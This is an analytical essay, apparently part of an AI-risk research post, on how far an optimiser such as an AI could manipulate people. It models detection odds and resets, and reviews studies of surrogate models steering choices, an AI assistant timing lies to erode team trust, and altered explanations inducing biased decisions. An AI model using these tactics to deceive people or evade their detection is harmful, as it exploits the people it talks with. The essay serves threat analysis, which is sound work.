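Without resets, the result depends only on how the chance of success compares with the chance of detection. An optimiser that lowered the chance of detection from 0.05 to 0.01 would succeed half the time, and at 0.001 it would succeed 91% of the time. If the person never noticed anything, an optimiser without resets would do as well as one with them. In this model, the impossibility of a reset protects people only if they notice attempts and act on what they notice.

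Optimisers also have partial substitutes for a reset. After being detected, a fraudster can come back under a new name and address. If the employee fails to recognise them four times out of five, only one detection in five ends the attempts for good. This lowers the chance of a final detection from 0.05 to 0.01 per attempt and raises the chance of eventual success from 17% to 50%.

The calculation assumes independence, meaning that each attempt has the same chances whatever happened before. With real people this can fail in several ways:

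- The 0.01 may describe differences between people. If one person in 100 always falls for a certain trick and the others never do, resetting one of the others 300 times achieves nothing.
- A person returned to exactly the same state would probably respond to the same message in the same way. The optimiser would then need 300 different messages, and variations on one bad idea would tend to fail together.
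- Failed attempts may arouse suspicion. If each one raises the chance of detection by one percentage point, the chance of ever succeeding without resets drops from 17% to about 9%.
- The optimiser may learn from its failures, or the person may come to trust it. If each failed attempt instead raises the chance of success by one percentage point, the chance of ever succeeding rises to about 57%.

The figures of 9% and 57% start from the same first attempt and differ only in how a failed attempt changes the target. So it matters a great deal whether contact makes a person warier or more trusting.

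### A case where one reset reveals everything

How much a reset can be worth is easiest to see in cryptography, where it can be worked out exactly. An identification scheme designed by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr lets a device prove that it holds a secret number $x$ without revealing it. The device picks a random number $k$ and commits to it by sending a value from which nobody can feasibly work $k$ out. The verifier, who wants proof, then sends a number $c$ as a challenge, and the device replies with

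$$s = k + cx \bmod q$$

The expression "mod $q$" means the remainder after division by $q$. The verifier can check the reply against the commitment and the device's public key without learning $x$.

Take $q = 11$, $k = 4$ and $x = 7$. If the challenge is 2, the device computes $4 + 14 = 18$ and replies with 7, the remainder after dividing by 11. This reply does not reveal $x$, because for each of its eleven possible values, some $k$ would produce the same reply. More runs do not help, because the device picks a new $k$ every time, so each run gives the verifier another equation but also another unknown.

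Now suppose the verifier can reset the device to the moment just after it picked $k = 4$. This time the verifier sends the challenge 5. The device computes $4 + 35 = 39$ and replies with 6. Subtracting the first equation from the second removes $k$:

$$(5 - 2)\,x = 6 - 7 \pmod{11}, \quad\text{so}\quad 3x = 10 \pmod{11}$$

Since $3 \times 7 = 21$ leaves a remainder of 10, the secret is 7. Anyone could break a scheme with numbers this small by trying every possibility, so real schemes use a $q$ with dozens of digits. The subtraction is still easy at that size, but without such a slip, no known method finds $x$ on an ordinary computer in a practical time.

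This example illustrates a point about noise and is not evidence about people. Nobody's mind contains a secret that two replies and a subtraction would expose. But the random $k$ hides $x$ somewhat as a passing mood can hide someone's lasting inclinations. If an optimiser could ask a person two different questions while the person was in exactly the same mood, it would not have to average thousands of answers to separate those inclinations from the mood.

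### Mistakes that end the search

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) offers a more general result from learning theory about exploring without resets. It considers an agent that must learn which actions earn rewards by trying them. The agent's regret is the gap between what it earns and what the best possible policy would have earned. A trap is a state that, once entered, makes regret grow in proportion to time, however well the agent behaves afterwards.

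Kosoy's example has two possible worlds. In one, action *a* earns a reward of 1 every time, while action *b* moves the agent permanently into a state where it earns nothing. In the other, the actions are swapped. The agent doesn't know which world it is in. If it starts with *a*, it loses everything in the second world, and if it starts with *b*, it loses everything in the first. If it chooses by tossing a coin, it loses about half the possible reward on average in either world. No algorithm does well in both worlds, however much time it has, because the agent may already be trapped by the time it learns which action was dangerous.

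Theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps, or that the world resets after each episode. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for sufficiently general worlds on the assumption of resets eventually enter every trap they encounter. That is acceptable for a program learning a video game, but it would be ruinous for a fraudster with only one employee to target, because the employee may report the first clumsy message.

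The result rules out a guarantee that covers every possible world, but it does not show that an optimiser will usually fail in the world it is in. Some prior knowledge can make a great difference. Kosoy's remedy lets the agent hand any decision to an advisor, who must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of choosing the best action. The agent acts alone only when it is confident that an action is safe.

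Kosoy proves that, under these conditions, regret has a bound that grows more slowly than the agent's planning period. If that period becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound grows about 1,000-fold and the agent hands only about ten times as many decisions to the advisor. The proof covers a setting with a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses about the world, which is far simpler than a conversation.

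Kosoy had in mind machines that must not make fatal errors, such as ones that control a spaceship or perform surgery. But an optimiser that targets people can also get advice. A fraudster can ask an experienced accomplice, and a language model's training text contains many accounts of scams and of how the victims noticed. Neither source is as reliable as the advisor in the theorem, but both should help an optimiser avoid the obvious mistakes, at least with familiar kinds of manipulation.

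The person being targeted cannot start over either. An employee who releases a payment or gives away a password may regret it within the hour, but the damage can be permanent, just as the fraudster cannot undo being detected.

### When lasting change helps the optimiser

Resetting a target lets an optimiser compare approaches from the same starting point, but it also erases any influence built up over earlier contacts. Confidence tricksters, for example, often gain a victim's trust through several honest and helpful contacts before they ask for anything. They would lose that trust if they reset the victim after each contact.

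The best-studied example is repetition, which tends to make people rate a statement as truer. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes an early study in which people rated the validity of statements three times, two weeks apart. They rated repeated statements as more valid than new ones, for both true and false statements.

*Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* sets out the usual explanation for why repetition increases belief, which is that people find a familiar claim easier to process and take this ease as a sign of truth. As the title indicates, the effect also appeared among people who accepted the science that the claims contradicted.

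Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for small studies' tendency to report larger effects, they estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). If ratings followed a bell curve, a repeated statement would get a higher rating than a comparable new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

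The correction was necessary because an earlier review had found that 96% of studies reported a significant effect, which suggests that some failures were never published. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) provides stronger evidence because it was a Registered Report. The journal reviewed and accepted the plan before the researchers collected the data, so the outcome could not decide whether the study appeared. Among 567 people, repeated statements got an average rating of 4.52 and new ones 4.14. The effect was present immediately and after a day, a week and a month.

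People also rate a statement as truer the more often they see it. Most studies repeat a statement three times at most, but *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) found this pattern in one experiment that showed statements up to 9 times and in another that showed them up to 27 times.

The exact wording of a repeated claim may not matter much. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between statements repeated word for word and statements reworded to keep the same meaning, though only 16 of their 366 effect sizes came from reworded statements. If this holds, an optimiser can try new wording in every message while repeating the claim. Even a message that fails as a test would then make the claim a little more familiar.

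This evidence is limited. Most of the statements were trivia that participants had no way of knowing, and repetition did not reliably make extremely implausible ones seem truer. The effect for news headlines was only 0.17. Rating a claim as slightly truer is also very different from sending someone money.

Repetition also had much less effect when participants judged a statement's truth when they first saw it. The effect then averaged only 0.10, and the data were compatible with no effect. An employee deciding whether a payment request is genuine makes the same kind of judgement, so repetition should help less with a direct request than with background claims that people absorb without thinking about them. However, Ye and colleagues cite evidence that the protection from this early judgement fades after about two days.

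Cues that a statement was false, such as a correction or an unreliable source, reversed the average effect to −0.18, meaning that people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. This average comes from studies that also differed in other ways, but it fits the detection example. Once people recognise a source as unreliable, further repetition can make its claims less believable. General warnings that some statements might be false made no measurable difference.

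A person may also come to depend on the source itself. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were more emotionally dependent on it at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for initial dependence. They were also lonelier and socialised less with other people. Those who trusted the chatbot more also tended to be more dependent on it.

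These links do not show that contact causes dependence. Participants were randomly assigned a version of the chatbot but chose how long to talk to it, so those who were becoming attached may have talked more. The researchers measured trust only at the end, so attachment may have led to trust rather than the reverse. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot. Average dependence was low, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

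The random assignment supports firmer conclusions about design. People with the engaging voice talked to the chatbot for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 minutes for those who used text. At the same amount of use, people with the engaging voice were less dependent on the chatbot than those who used text, although the difference shrank among heavier users. A design choice can therefore increase use without necessarily making people more dependent.

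Fang and colleagues also did not test whether dependent users were easier to influence. The chatbot did not try to change what users believed or did, and four weeks is short compared with the time people take to rely on a friend or an adviser. Researchers would have to build up trust first, and only then try to mislead people, to learn whether dependence moves someone towards the 57% case or whether familiarity also makes a change in the chatbot's behaviour easier to notice.

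## How well can a model of a person stand in for the person?

An optimiser that cannot reset or inspect a person can run its search on a model of the person instead. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) attacked people this way in three laboratory games.

### Steering choices with a small network

They started from records of how people played each game when nobody was trying to influence them. The records for one game came from an earlier study, and the researchers collected the rest themselves. They then trained a recurrent network to predict each player's next choice. Such a network carries a short list of numbers, its internal state, from one turn to the next and updates the list after every choice and reward. Training adjusted the network to make this total as small as possible:

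$$L(\Theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log \pi^n_t(a^n_t)$$

Here $a^n_t$ is what person $n$ chose on turn $t$, $\pi^n_t(a^n_t)$ is the probability the network gave this choice beforehand, and $\Theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. A choice the network had rated 80% likely adds 0.22 to the total, and one it had rated 20% likely adds 1.61. The networks had at most ten cells.

Next, the researchers froze the network and used it as a surrogate. A second program, the adversary, played against it and earned a reward whenever the network behaved as the researchers intended. They did not train the adversary on people, because training takes a very large number of rounds and people respond slowly.

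Finally, the adversary played against new people. It had no access to their thoughts, so in two of the games it used the network's internal state as a substitute for each person's own. The network updated that state using the person's actual choices.

In one game, players chose between two squares 100 times, and a smiley face meant they had earned a cent. Before each choice, the adversary chose which squares would pay, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game. Its goal was to make players prefer one particular square. In another game, players pressed the space bar when a common shape appeared and held back when a rare one did. The adversary could only change the order of the shapes and received no information about how the player was doing.

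In the third game, a player received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest any part of it. The researchers tripled the investment and passed it to the adversary, which chose how much to pay back. They trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two sides' total earnings equal.

| Game | People behind the model | New people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
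| Two squares | 484 | 157 | Players chose the target square 70% of the time, against 50% for no preference |
| Space bar | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Investment, greedy adversary | 232 | 209 | The adversary earned significantly more than random repayments did |
| Investment, fair adversary | 232 | 155 | The gap in earnings was significantly smaller than with random repayments |

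In simulations of the game with two squares, the adversary rewarded the target when the player would choose it and the other square when the player would not. It typically started with a run of rewards on the target, then assigned rewards to the other square once the player had settled on the target. Some simulated players tended to try the other square once and then return to the target, so the adversary rewarded the other square just after they had left it.

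In the space-bar game, the optimiser placed more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people made more mistakes, but kept them spread out enough that players could not do well by concentrating only briefly. The greedy investment partner repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and paid nothing in the last round. Nobody had programmed this sequence, which resembles the way a confidence trickster deals honestly before cheating.

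The adversary made the model choose the target square 76.4% of the time, and about three quarters of the bias above 50% carried over to real players. The researchers suggest that part of the drop may come from differences between the people whose data trained the model and those who faced the adversary.

An adversary trained on a poor model of people would have lost far more of its effect when used on people. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each option gives. This adversary made Q-learners choose the target 73.4% of the time, but only 58.1% against the network that modelled people. The adversary trained on the model of people did even worse against Q-learners, at 55.2%. People and Q-learners both learn from rewards, but they differ enough in how they learn that strategies that work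 on one mostly fail on the other.

These games are much simpler than a conversation. In the game with two squares, the adversary had four options on each turn, the player had two, and very little money was at stake. Preferring one square is also not clearly a mistake when both pay out equally often. The investment game comes closer to manipulation in the ordinary sense, since the greedy adversary gained people's trust and then exploited it.

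### Misleading people who take advice

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) studied teams of three students and an AI assistant, rather than single players. Each team worked through 25 trivia questions. In each round, the students first answered alone, then saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question and divided "influence points" among themselves and the assistant. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right.

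For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. After that, it chose each round whether to answer correctly or lie. When it lied, it backed the answer of the student who had been most accurate so far, provided that student was wrong. Each lie could lose the team points, but it also made the students trust the assistant less, so later lies would do less damage. To time its lies well, the assistant needed a model of how trust changes.

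The researchers tried two such models. One came from psychology and treated trust $t$ as a random quantity that depends on how often the assistant has been right ($n_s$) and wrong ($n_f$):

$$t \sim \text{Beta}(1 + w_s n_s,\; 1 + w_f n_f)$$

The weights $w_s$ and $w_f$ set how strongly people react to successes and failures. The average of this distribution is the first number in the brackets divided by the sum of both. If both weights are 1, average trust in an assistant with eight right answers and two wrong ones is 9/12, or 75%. One more wrong answer lowers it to 9/13, or 69%. The other model was a small neural network trained to predict how teams divided their points from everyone's record over the previous five rounds. It predicted the behaviour of teams left out of its training better than the psychological model did.

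The learned model also led to a more harmful attack. The 13 teams that faced the assistant with this model scored significantly lower than they had without an attack, and significantly lower than the 12 teams that faced the assistant with the psychological model. Those 12 teams also scored lower under attack, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12).

The better model may not explain all of the difference in results, because the two assistants also differed in what they maximised and how far ahead they planned. A fuller test would also need an assistant that lied equally often but at random moments, since any wrong answer hurts a team that listens to it.

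The teams came to distrust the assistant, but only after it had lost them points. They did not learn to trust their best member more or their worst member less. The attack also depended on everyone learning immediately who had been right. Musaffar and colleagues point out that real decisions seldom give such quick, clear feedback, and they expect the attack to be largely ineffective outside the laboratory.

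A third experiment most resembles the attacks on image classifiers, because it used gradients computed through the surrogate. In many workplaces, software recommends a decision and explains it by listing how much each fact counted for or against it. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin altered the explanations but not the recommendations.

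They first collected decisions on four tasks, such as judging whether a person earns more than $50,000 or whether a defendant will reoffend. Between 42 and 80 people worked on each task and made 15 decisions each, so each model learned from at most 1,200 decisions. The model $H$ predicted a person's decision from the facts of the case $x$, the recommendation $y^m$ and the explanation $e$. The search then looked for a new explanation $e'$ that would bring the predicted decision as close as possible to a chosen target $\hat{y}$:

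$$e' = \arg\min_{e'} L\big(H(x, y^m, e'),\, \hat{y}\big)$$

$L$ measures the gap between the prediction and the target. The new explanation still had to support the software's recommendation, since one that contradicted it would look odd.

The targets were discriminatory. In the income task, for example, the aim was to make people judge that men earned more than $50,000 and women less. New participants who saw the altered explanations made significantly more unfair decisions in three of the four tasks, on one of the two fairness measures in each. The evidence was weaker in the fourth. Participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent and useful as ordinary ones, which suggests they noticed nothing wrong, although these ratings do not directly measure suspicion.

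The models behind this attack predicted only 65% to 79% of individual decisions correctly, but such a model can still be good enough for a search. Suppose that 50% of people say yes after reading one explanation and 60% after reading another. A model with both figures exactly right would correctly predict only 50% of individual answers to the first and 60% to the second, because answers also depend on the person and their mood. It would still identify the more effective explanation every time.

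When Li and Yin instead aimed the same search at decisions that were probably correct, people became significantly more accurate in three of the four tasks.

### Predicting a crowd and predicting one person

Models for particular games and forms are fairly easy to build, but to influence people in general, an optimiser needs a model that is accurate and also works in new situations. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) describes how psychologists have tended to gain one at the expense of the other. The theory that people act rationally applies to any situation but often makes wrong predictions. Psychologists later documented many specific biases, but it is hard to know which will dominate in an unfamiliar setting.

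Researchers have compared theories of choice most thoroughly on simple gambles. In one common form of the rational theory, the probability that people choose a gamble is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\sum_i p_i\, u(x_i)\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $x_i$ and $u$ measures how much people value that outcome. Suppose someone must choose between a certain $40 and a 50% chance of $100, and that $u$ is the number of dollars divided by 20. The certain $40 then has a value of 2 and the gamble a value of 2.5, so the model predicts that people will gamble about 62% of the time. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, allows people to distort probabilities. If a 50% chance feels like 42%, the gamble's value falls to 2.1 and the prediction falls to about 52%.

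In a 2015 competition to predict how people choose between gambles, models designed by psychologists and economists tended to beat standard machine learning, but only 90 pairs of gambles were available for training. A later competition provided 210 pairs, and fairly generic machine-learning models won. With more than 10,000 pairs, a neural network with no built-in theory beat every existing psychological theory, but a mixture of classic theories did as well as the network and needed far less data.

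In these contests, models predicted the share of a group that would choose each gamble, which is easier than predicting one person's choice. If 62% of people gamble, a model that predicts 62% is right about the group. With no other information about a particular person, the best prediction is that they will gamble, which will be wrong 38% of the time.

Language models also seem to predict groups better than individuals. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked a language model to predict the results of survey experiments in the United States, and its predicted average effects correlated strongly with the measured ones. In 2025 Olivier Toubia, Tianyi Peng and colleagues tested "digital twins", language models that answer as particular people, using what those people have said about themselves. The twins' answers correlated only modestly with their human counterparts' answers and varied less.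 Detailed information about each person helped the twins reproduce differences between people but did little to improve predictions of exact answers.

Part of the shortfall comes from people's own inconsistency. Suppose a woman answers yes to a certain question 90% of the time, and the rest depends on her mood. If a researcher asks her twice, her answers will agree with a probability of

$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$$

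A model that always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time. No model can do better unless it also predicts her moods.

Researchers estimate this noise from test-retest reliability, which measures how closely people reproduce their own answers when they retake a test. It indicates how high a model's score could be, but as the example shows, a model can score above the agreement rate. The limit is clearer for correlations. If the answers from two sessions correlate at 0.64, even predictions based on perfect knowledge of people's stable inclinations would correlate with the answers from one session at only 0.8, the square root of 0.64.

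In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people at length and had a language model answer questions as each person would. They compared the model's accuracy with how well people reproduced their own answers two weeks later, a measure known as test-retest reliability. The simulations came closer to this standard on a survey of attitudes than in economic games. A score relative to this standard can sound more impressive than the raw result. If people repeat 80% of their answers and a model matches 60% of their original answers, the model scores 75% relative to the standard but still gets 40% of the answers wrong.

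A very accurate model of a person may still be of little use to an optimiser. If an employee refuses 98% of unusual payment requests, a model that always predicts refusal will be right 98% of the time, but a fraudster could not use it to find a request that might work. An optimiser needs a model that predicts how the employee's answer would change with the message, and tests based on ordinary survey questions do not measure that directly.

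Meta's TRIBE models predict brain-scan responses to films from the pictures, sound and dialogue. An optimiser could search such a model for a clip predicted to strongly activate a chosen brain region, but influencing a decision would also require knowing how that activation affects it.

### Accuracy where the search ends up

Researchers usually test a model on inputs similar to those it learned from, but a search can lead to very different inputs. Suppose one kind of strange message makes up one in a million of the messages people normally receive. A test on 10,000 ordinary messages will probably include none of them, so the model will get the same score whether it predicts people's reactions to them perfectly or not at all.

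The search also makes the problem worse by favouring the model's mistakes. For example, a search might cover 500 ordinary messages and 500 strange ones. In both groups, true success rates follow a bell curve around 10%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The model's estimates are typically off by half a point for the ordinary messages and three points for the strange ones, because it has little data on strange messages.

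| Most promising message | Estimated success | True success |
|---|---|---|
| Among the ordinary ones | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| Among the strange ones | 19.6% | 11.0% |

These are the results to expect on average. An optimiser that relies on the estimates will choose the strange message, although the best-looking ordinary one would work more often. The strange message ranked highest mainly because the model overestimated how well it would work. Reward models, which stand in for human raters in training, can have the same problem.

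Dezfouli and colleagues note that, in their method, an adversary may push the surrogate into situations that never came up in ordinary play, where its predictions are poor. They used small networks partly to avoid this. As another precaution, Li and Yin randomly hid or exaggerated facts in some of the explanations in their training data. This probably helped, because their models were trained on people's reactions to odd explanations.

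An optimiser can also stay close to familiar inputs, for instance by choosing among messages that people have written. Or it can test its best inputs on people, add their responses to the training data and search again. Dezfouli and colleagues conjecture that repeating these steps would often eventually produce the intended behaviour, but each round needs new people.

Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in 2025, shows how hard it is to tell whether a model will predict people's behaviour accurately in new situations. They further trained a language model on people's choices in a large collection of psychology experiments. In nearly all the experiments, it predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did. Critics replied that Centaur may rely on patterns in earlier choices instead of the task, because it often kept predicting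 the original choices when the critics removed or changed the instructions. A fraudster who uses a model to test changes to a message's wording needs it to respond to those changes as a person would.

Language models can behave quite differently from people. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* tested them with nudges, such as a default option, a recommendation or a highlighted item, in tasks where a decision-maker can pay to uncover information before choosing. The models differed systematically from people. Some chose without uncovering anything, while others paid for far too much information. Showing the models a few examples made some of them behave more like people, but hardly reduced their sensitivity to nudges. The study was mainly about AI agents that act on someone's behalf, and a model trained to imitate people might do better. But an optimiser that used these models as surrogates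 could easily pick nudges that work well on the model and poorly on people.

A similar caution applies to pictures. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that even when several networks gave an adversarial image the same label with high confidence, people seldom chose that label.

### Does chaos make people unpredictable?

Better data and larger models could reduce many of these errors. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use chaos theory to argue that some errors would remain for any intelligence, however great. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different outcomes. Weather is the classic example. After about ten days, the local historical average predicts it better than a detailed simulation does.

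Heninger (2023) analyses a simplified game of pinball. The ball bounces without friction between three disks of radius $R = 2$ centimetres, with a gap $L$ of at least 5 centimetres between any two disks. Two launches are identical except for a tiny sideways distance $db_0$ between their paths.

Because the disk is round, the two balls hit it at points where the surface faces slightly different directions. The difference in angle, $d\theta$, is at least $db_0/R$. A bounce doubles this difference, so the paths now diverge at an angle of $2\,d\theta$. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

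$$db_1 \geq 2L\,d\theta \geq \frac{2L}{R}\,db_0 = 5\,db_0$$

Each further bounce multiplies the distance by at least five, so after $N$ bounces it is at least $5^N db_0$. If the paths start one atom's width apart, about $10^{-10}$ metres, they are at least 2.4 centimetres apart after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball may hit the next disk in the middle while the other misses it.

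Launching the ball more precisely helps surprisingly little. With a million times more precision, a player can predict fewer than nine extra bounces, because nine bounces multiply an error by almost two million. The uncertainty principle in quantum mechanics also prevents anyone from launching the ball more precisely than the width of an atom without making its speed less certain.

Whether this applies to people depends on how chaotic the brain is. *Chaos in Humans* (2023), a survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, finds chaotic behaviour in single neurons, small networks of neurons and sense organs. The evidence for the brain as a whole is mixed. Electrodes on the scalp pick up clearly chaotic activity during epileptic seizures, but researchers disagree about whether normal activity is chaotic or just noisy. Where neurons behave chaotically, uncertainty usually grows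 substantially in less than a second.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that chaos in the brain would make it harder to manipulate a person by simulating their brain, trying many messages on the simulation and sending the one that worked best. In any behaviour that depends on chaos, even the most accurate simulation that physics allows would stop matching the person within about a second. The best available models of people might then be rules of thumb, much like those people already use to understand one another. Attacks that depend on a precise response to a particular picture or text would also be less likely to work.

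An optimiser rarely needs to know exactly what a person will do. It could simulate the person's response to each message 1,000 times and choose the message that succeeds most often. A message that works in 300 runs is a better choice than one that works in 100, even if no single run matches what the real person would do. Similarly, weather forecasters cannot say whether it will rain on a given day next July, but they know that July is usually warmer than January. AI Impacts acknowledges that such statistical predictions may be possible, but warns that in some chaotic systems the probabilities themselves change unpredictably.

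The adversary with the two squares used a network of at most ten cells and influenced people's choices over 100 turns, which take far longer than a second. Whatever chaos there was in the players' brains, a crude summary of their recent choices and rewards was evidently still useful for predicting simple behaviour. This is weaker evidence about complicated behaviour, such as how someone will respond to an unfamiliar moral argument.

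Another reply is that an optimiser can control something without predicting it far ahead. Heninger concedes that professional pinball players do well by avoiding the chaotic parts of the board. They catch the ball with a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to them. Someone who could nudge the ball during play would not need to avoid the disks. If they could correct its path to within a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce, the error would grow to only about half a millimetre before each correction. The player would only have to predict one bounce ahead, so the error growth that makes the twelfth bounce unpredictable would do no harm.

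A fraudster can work in the same way. They can read each of an employee's replies and adjust, so they do not need to predict the tenth reply before sending the first message. They can also steer the conversation towards situations where people behave predictably, such as following a familiar routine under time pressure.

Ordinary inputs can also make some chaotic brain activity more predictable. In rabbits, activity in the part of the brain that processes smells is normally chaotic but becomes periodic when the animal smells something it has learned to recognise. This does not show that anyone could steer a rabbit's behaviour, let alone a person's.

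According to AI Impacts, anyone who wanted complete control over a chaotic brain would have to make corrections faster than errors grow, which could mean more than once a second. If the uncertainty started with individual atoms inside the brain, some corrections would also have to be made there, and could not be made by sending the person messages. However, if averages over many atoms or neurons behave predictably, most of the important uncertainty would come from the person's surroundings, which an outsider can partly control.

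Few optimisers would need complete control. A fraudster who wants a payment released only has to keep the employee roughly on course for an afternoon. Chaos is a bigger problem for a plan that depends on a long chain of events that nobody will correct, such as a plan to reach a distant goal by making a remark that subtly changes how the listener speaks to the next person they meet, and so on. Chaos could also defeat a strange input whose effect depends on the exact state of the brain when it arrives.

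Correcting a model of a person requires more feedback from the real person. When a fraudster targets an employee, for example, each reply that helps the fraudster adjust also gives the employee another chance to notice that something is wrong.

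## Can trials on many people replace repeated trials on one?

An optimiser can spread its trials over many people instead of wearing out one person, and apply what it learns from the first thousand to the next thousand. The more alike people are, the better this works, because a message that persuades some of them is more likely to persuade others.

### When anyone will do

In the earlier example, an optimiser that kept making attempts on one person had a 17% chance, or one in six, of succeeding before the person detected it and ended contact. Suppose it can approach ten such people, who do not warn each other. It fails overall only if it fails with all ten, so its chance of at least one success is

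$$1 - \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^{10} \approx 84\%$$

The result depends heavily on the ten people not warning each other. If whoever detects an attempt warns the other nine, a single detection ends the search. The chance of success is then 17%, the same as with one person, however many people are added. If only one detection in five leads to a warning to everyone, an optimiser with an unlimited supply of people succeeds half the time.

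Differences between people don't reduce the optimiser's chance of success here. If one person in six always falls for the trick and the others never do, there is still an 84% chance that at least one of ten people chosen at random will fall for it. With a single target, even unlimited resets could be worthless, because that person may be one who never falls for it. The danger for the optimiser is that all ten people share a reason to refuse. If they work for a company that requires two signatures for every payment, they may all refuse because of that rule, and approaching ten of them is then hardly better than approaching one.

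A fraudster who needs one particular employee benefits from trials on other people only if those trials lead to better messages. If they raised the chance of success per attempt from 0.01 to 0.02, the chance of ever succeeding with the employee would rise from 17% to 29%. If they also lowered the chance of detection per attempt from 0.05 to 0.02, the chance of ever succeeding would rise to 50%. Whether trials can improve messages that much depends on how widely messages differ in their effects and how well the fraudster can use the results to tell good messages from bad ones.

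### What selection can gain

Suppose an optimiser has $K$ messages and $N$ people. It shows each message to an equal share of the people and keeps the message with the best average response. The true effects of the messages follow a bell curve with standard deviation $t$. Individual responses vary with standard deviation $\sigma$, so the average for one message has a typical error of

$$e = \sigma\sqrt{K/N}$$

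The message with the highest measured effect is usually both good and lucky. On average, it measures $m(K)\sqrt{t^2+e^2}$ above the mean of all the messages, where $m(K)$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard bell curve. But only a fraction $t^2/(t^2+e^2)$ of that lead is real. Multiplying the two gives the expected true gain over an average message:

$$\text{gain} = r\,t\,m(K), \qquad r = \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2+e^2}}$$

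Here $r$ is the correlation between measured and true effects. It is close to 1 when the tests are precise and close to 0 when they are mostly noise.

The table assumes that messages differ by $t = 2$ points on a 100-point scale, that individual responses vary by $\sigma = 25$ points, and that 100,000 people take part.

| Messages tested | People per message | $r$ | $m(K)$ | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
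| 10 | 10,000 | 0.99 | 1.54 | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.93 | 2.51 | 4.7 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.62 | 3.24 | 4.0 points |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.25 | 3.85 | 1.9 points |

Testing more messages helps at first, because the best of 100 is usually better than the best of ten. But $m(K)$ grows slowly, and each extra message leaves fewer people to test the others. The gain peaks at about 4.8 points with roughly 200 messages. Beyond that, the optimiser increasingly picks messages that scored well by chance. The winner among 1,000 messages will appear to be 10.4 points above average, but its true lead is 4.0.

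Testing on more people removes much of this problem. With 100 million people instead of 100,000, the gain from 10,000 messages would rise from 1.9 points to 7.6. Perfect measurement would raise it only to 7.7, so a larger gain would require better messages rather than more people.

The optimiser could also screen messages on a surrogate. If the surrogate's predictions correlate with true effects at only 0.3, the message it ranks highest out of a million gains 2.9 points, slightly less than the best message from a test of ten on real people. But screening uses up no people, so the optimiser could use the surrogate to pick 100 of the million messages and then test those on the 100,000 people, which would gain about 6.8 points. This calculation assumes that the surrogate is as accurate about the messages it ranks highest as about ordinary ones, which the earlier example of strange messages gives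 reason to doubt.

### What adaptive search would change

The table also covers only tests that are fully planned in advance. An optimiser could do better by dropping poor messages early. With 1,000 messages, it might use half the people for a rough first test, then use the other half to compare the 100 messages that scored best more precisely. This would raise the expected gain from 4.0 points to about 5.5 with the same number of people.

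Writing new messages based on the winners could help much more. Suppose the optimiser makes ten variants of its current best message in each round, and these are as good as the original on average but differ by one point. Testing them on 10,000 people would then gain about 1.2 points. Ten such rounds would use the same total of 100,000 people and gain 12 points, more than twice as much as the best single test. Ponce and colleagues used a similar method to improve pictures for a monkey's neurons, but they tested every round on the same animal.

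The 12-point figure is optimistic, because most changes to an already good message probably make it worse, and a person who already agrees with a message has little room to move further. But the example shows that the formula is not an upper limit on what trials can achieve. The formula describes choosing from a fixed list, while the attacks on image classifiers worked by repeatedly improving an input.

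### Rare large successes

A bell curve makes very large effects extremely rare. If a few messages worked far better than the rest, testing many messages less precisely would be a much better strategy. Suppose one message in 1,000 moves people by 20 points and the others do nothing. A test of 100 messages has a 10% chance of including one that works, so its expected gain is 1.9 points. A test of 1,000 messages has a 63% chance. With 100 people per message, the typical error is 2.5 points, so a 20-point effect still stands out, and the expected gain is 12.6 points.

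In an A/B test, a company randomly shows some users one version of a product and others another, then compares the results. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, worked out when many small tests beat a few large ones. The answer depends on how quickly effects become rarer as they get larger. Roughly, if doubling the size of an effect makes it less than eight times rarer, a company should try many ideas on fewer users each. By comparison, on a bell curve, effects of at least four standard deviations are about 700 times rarer than effects of at least two.

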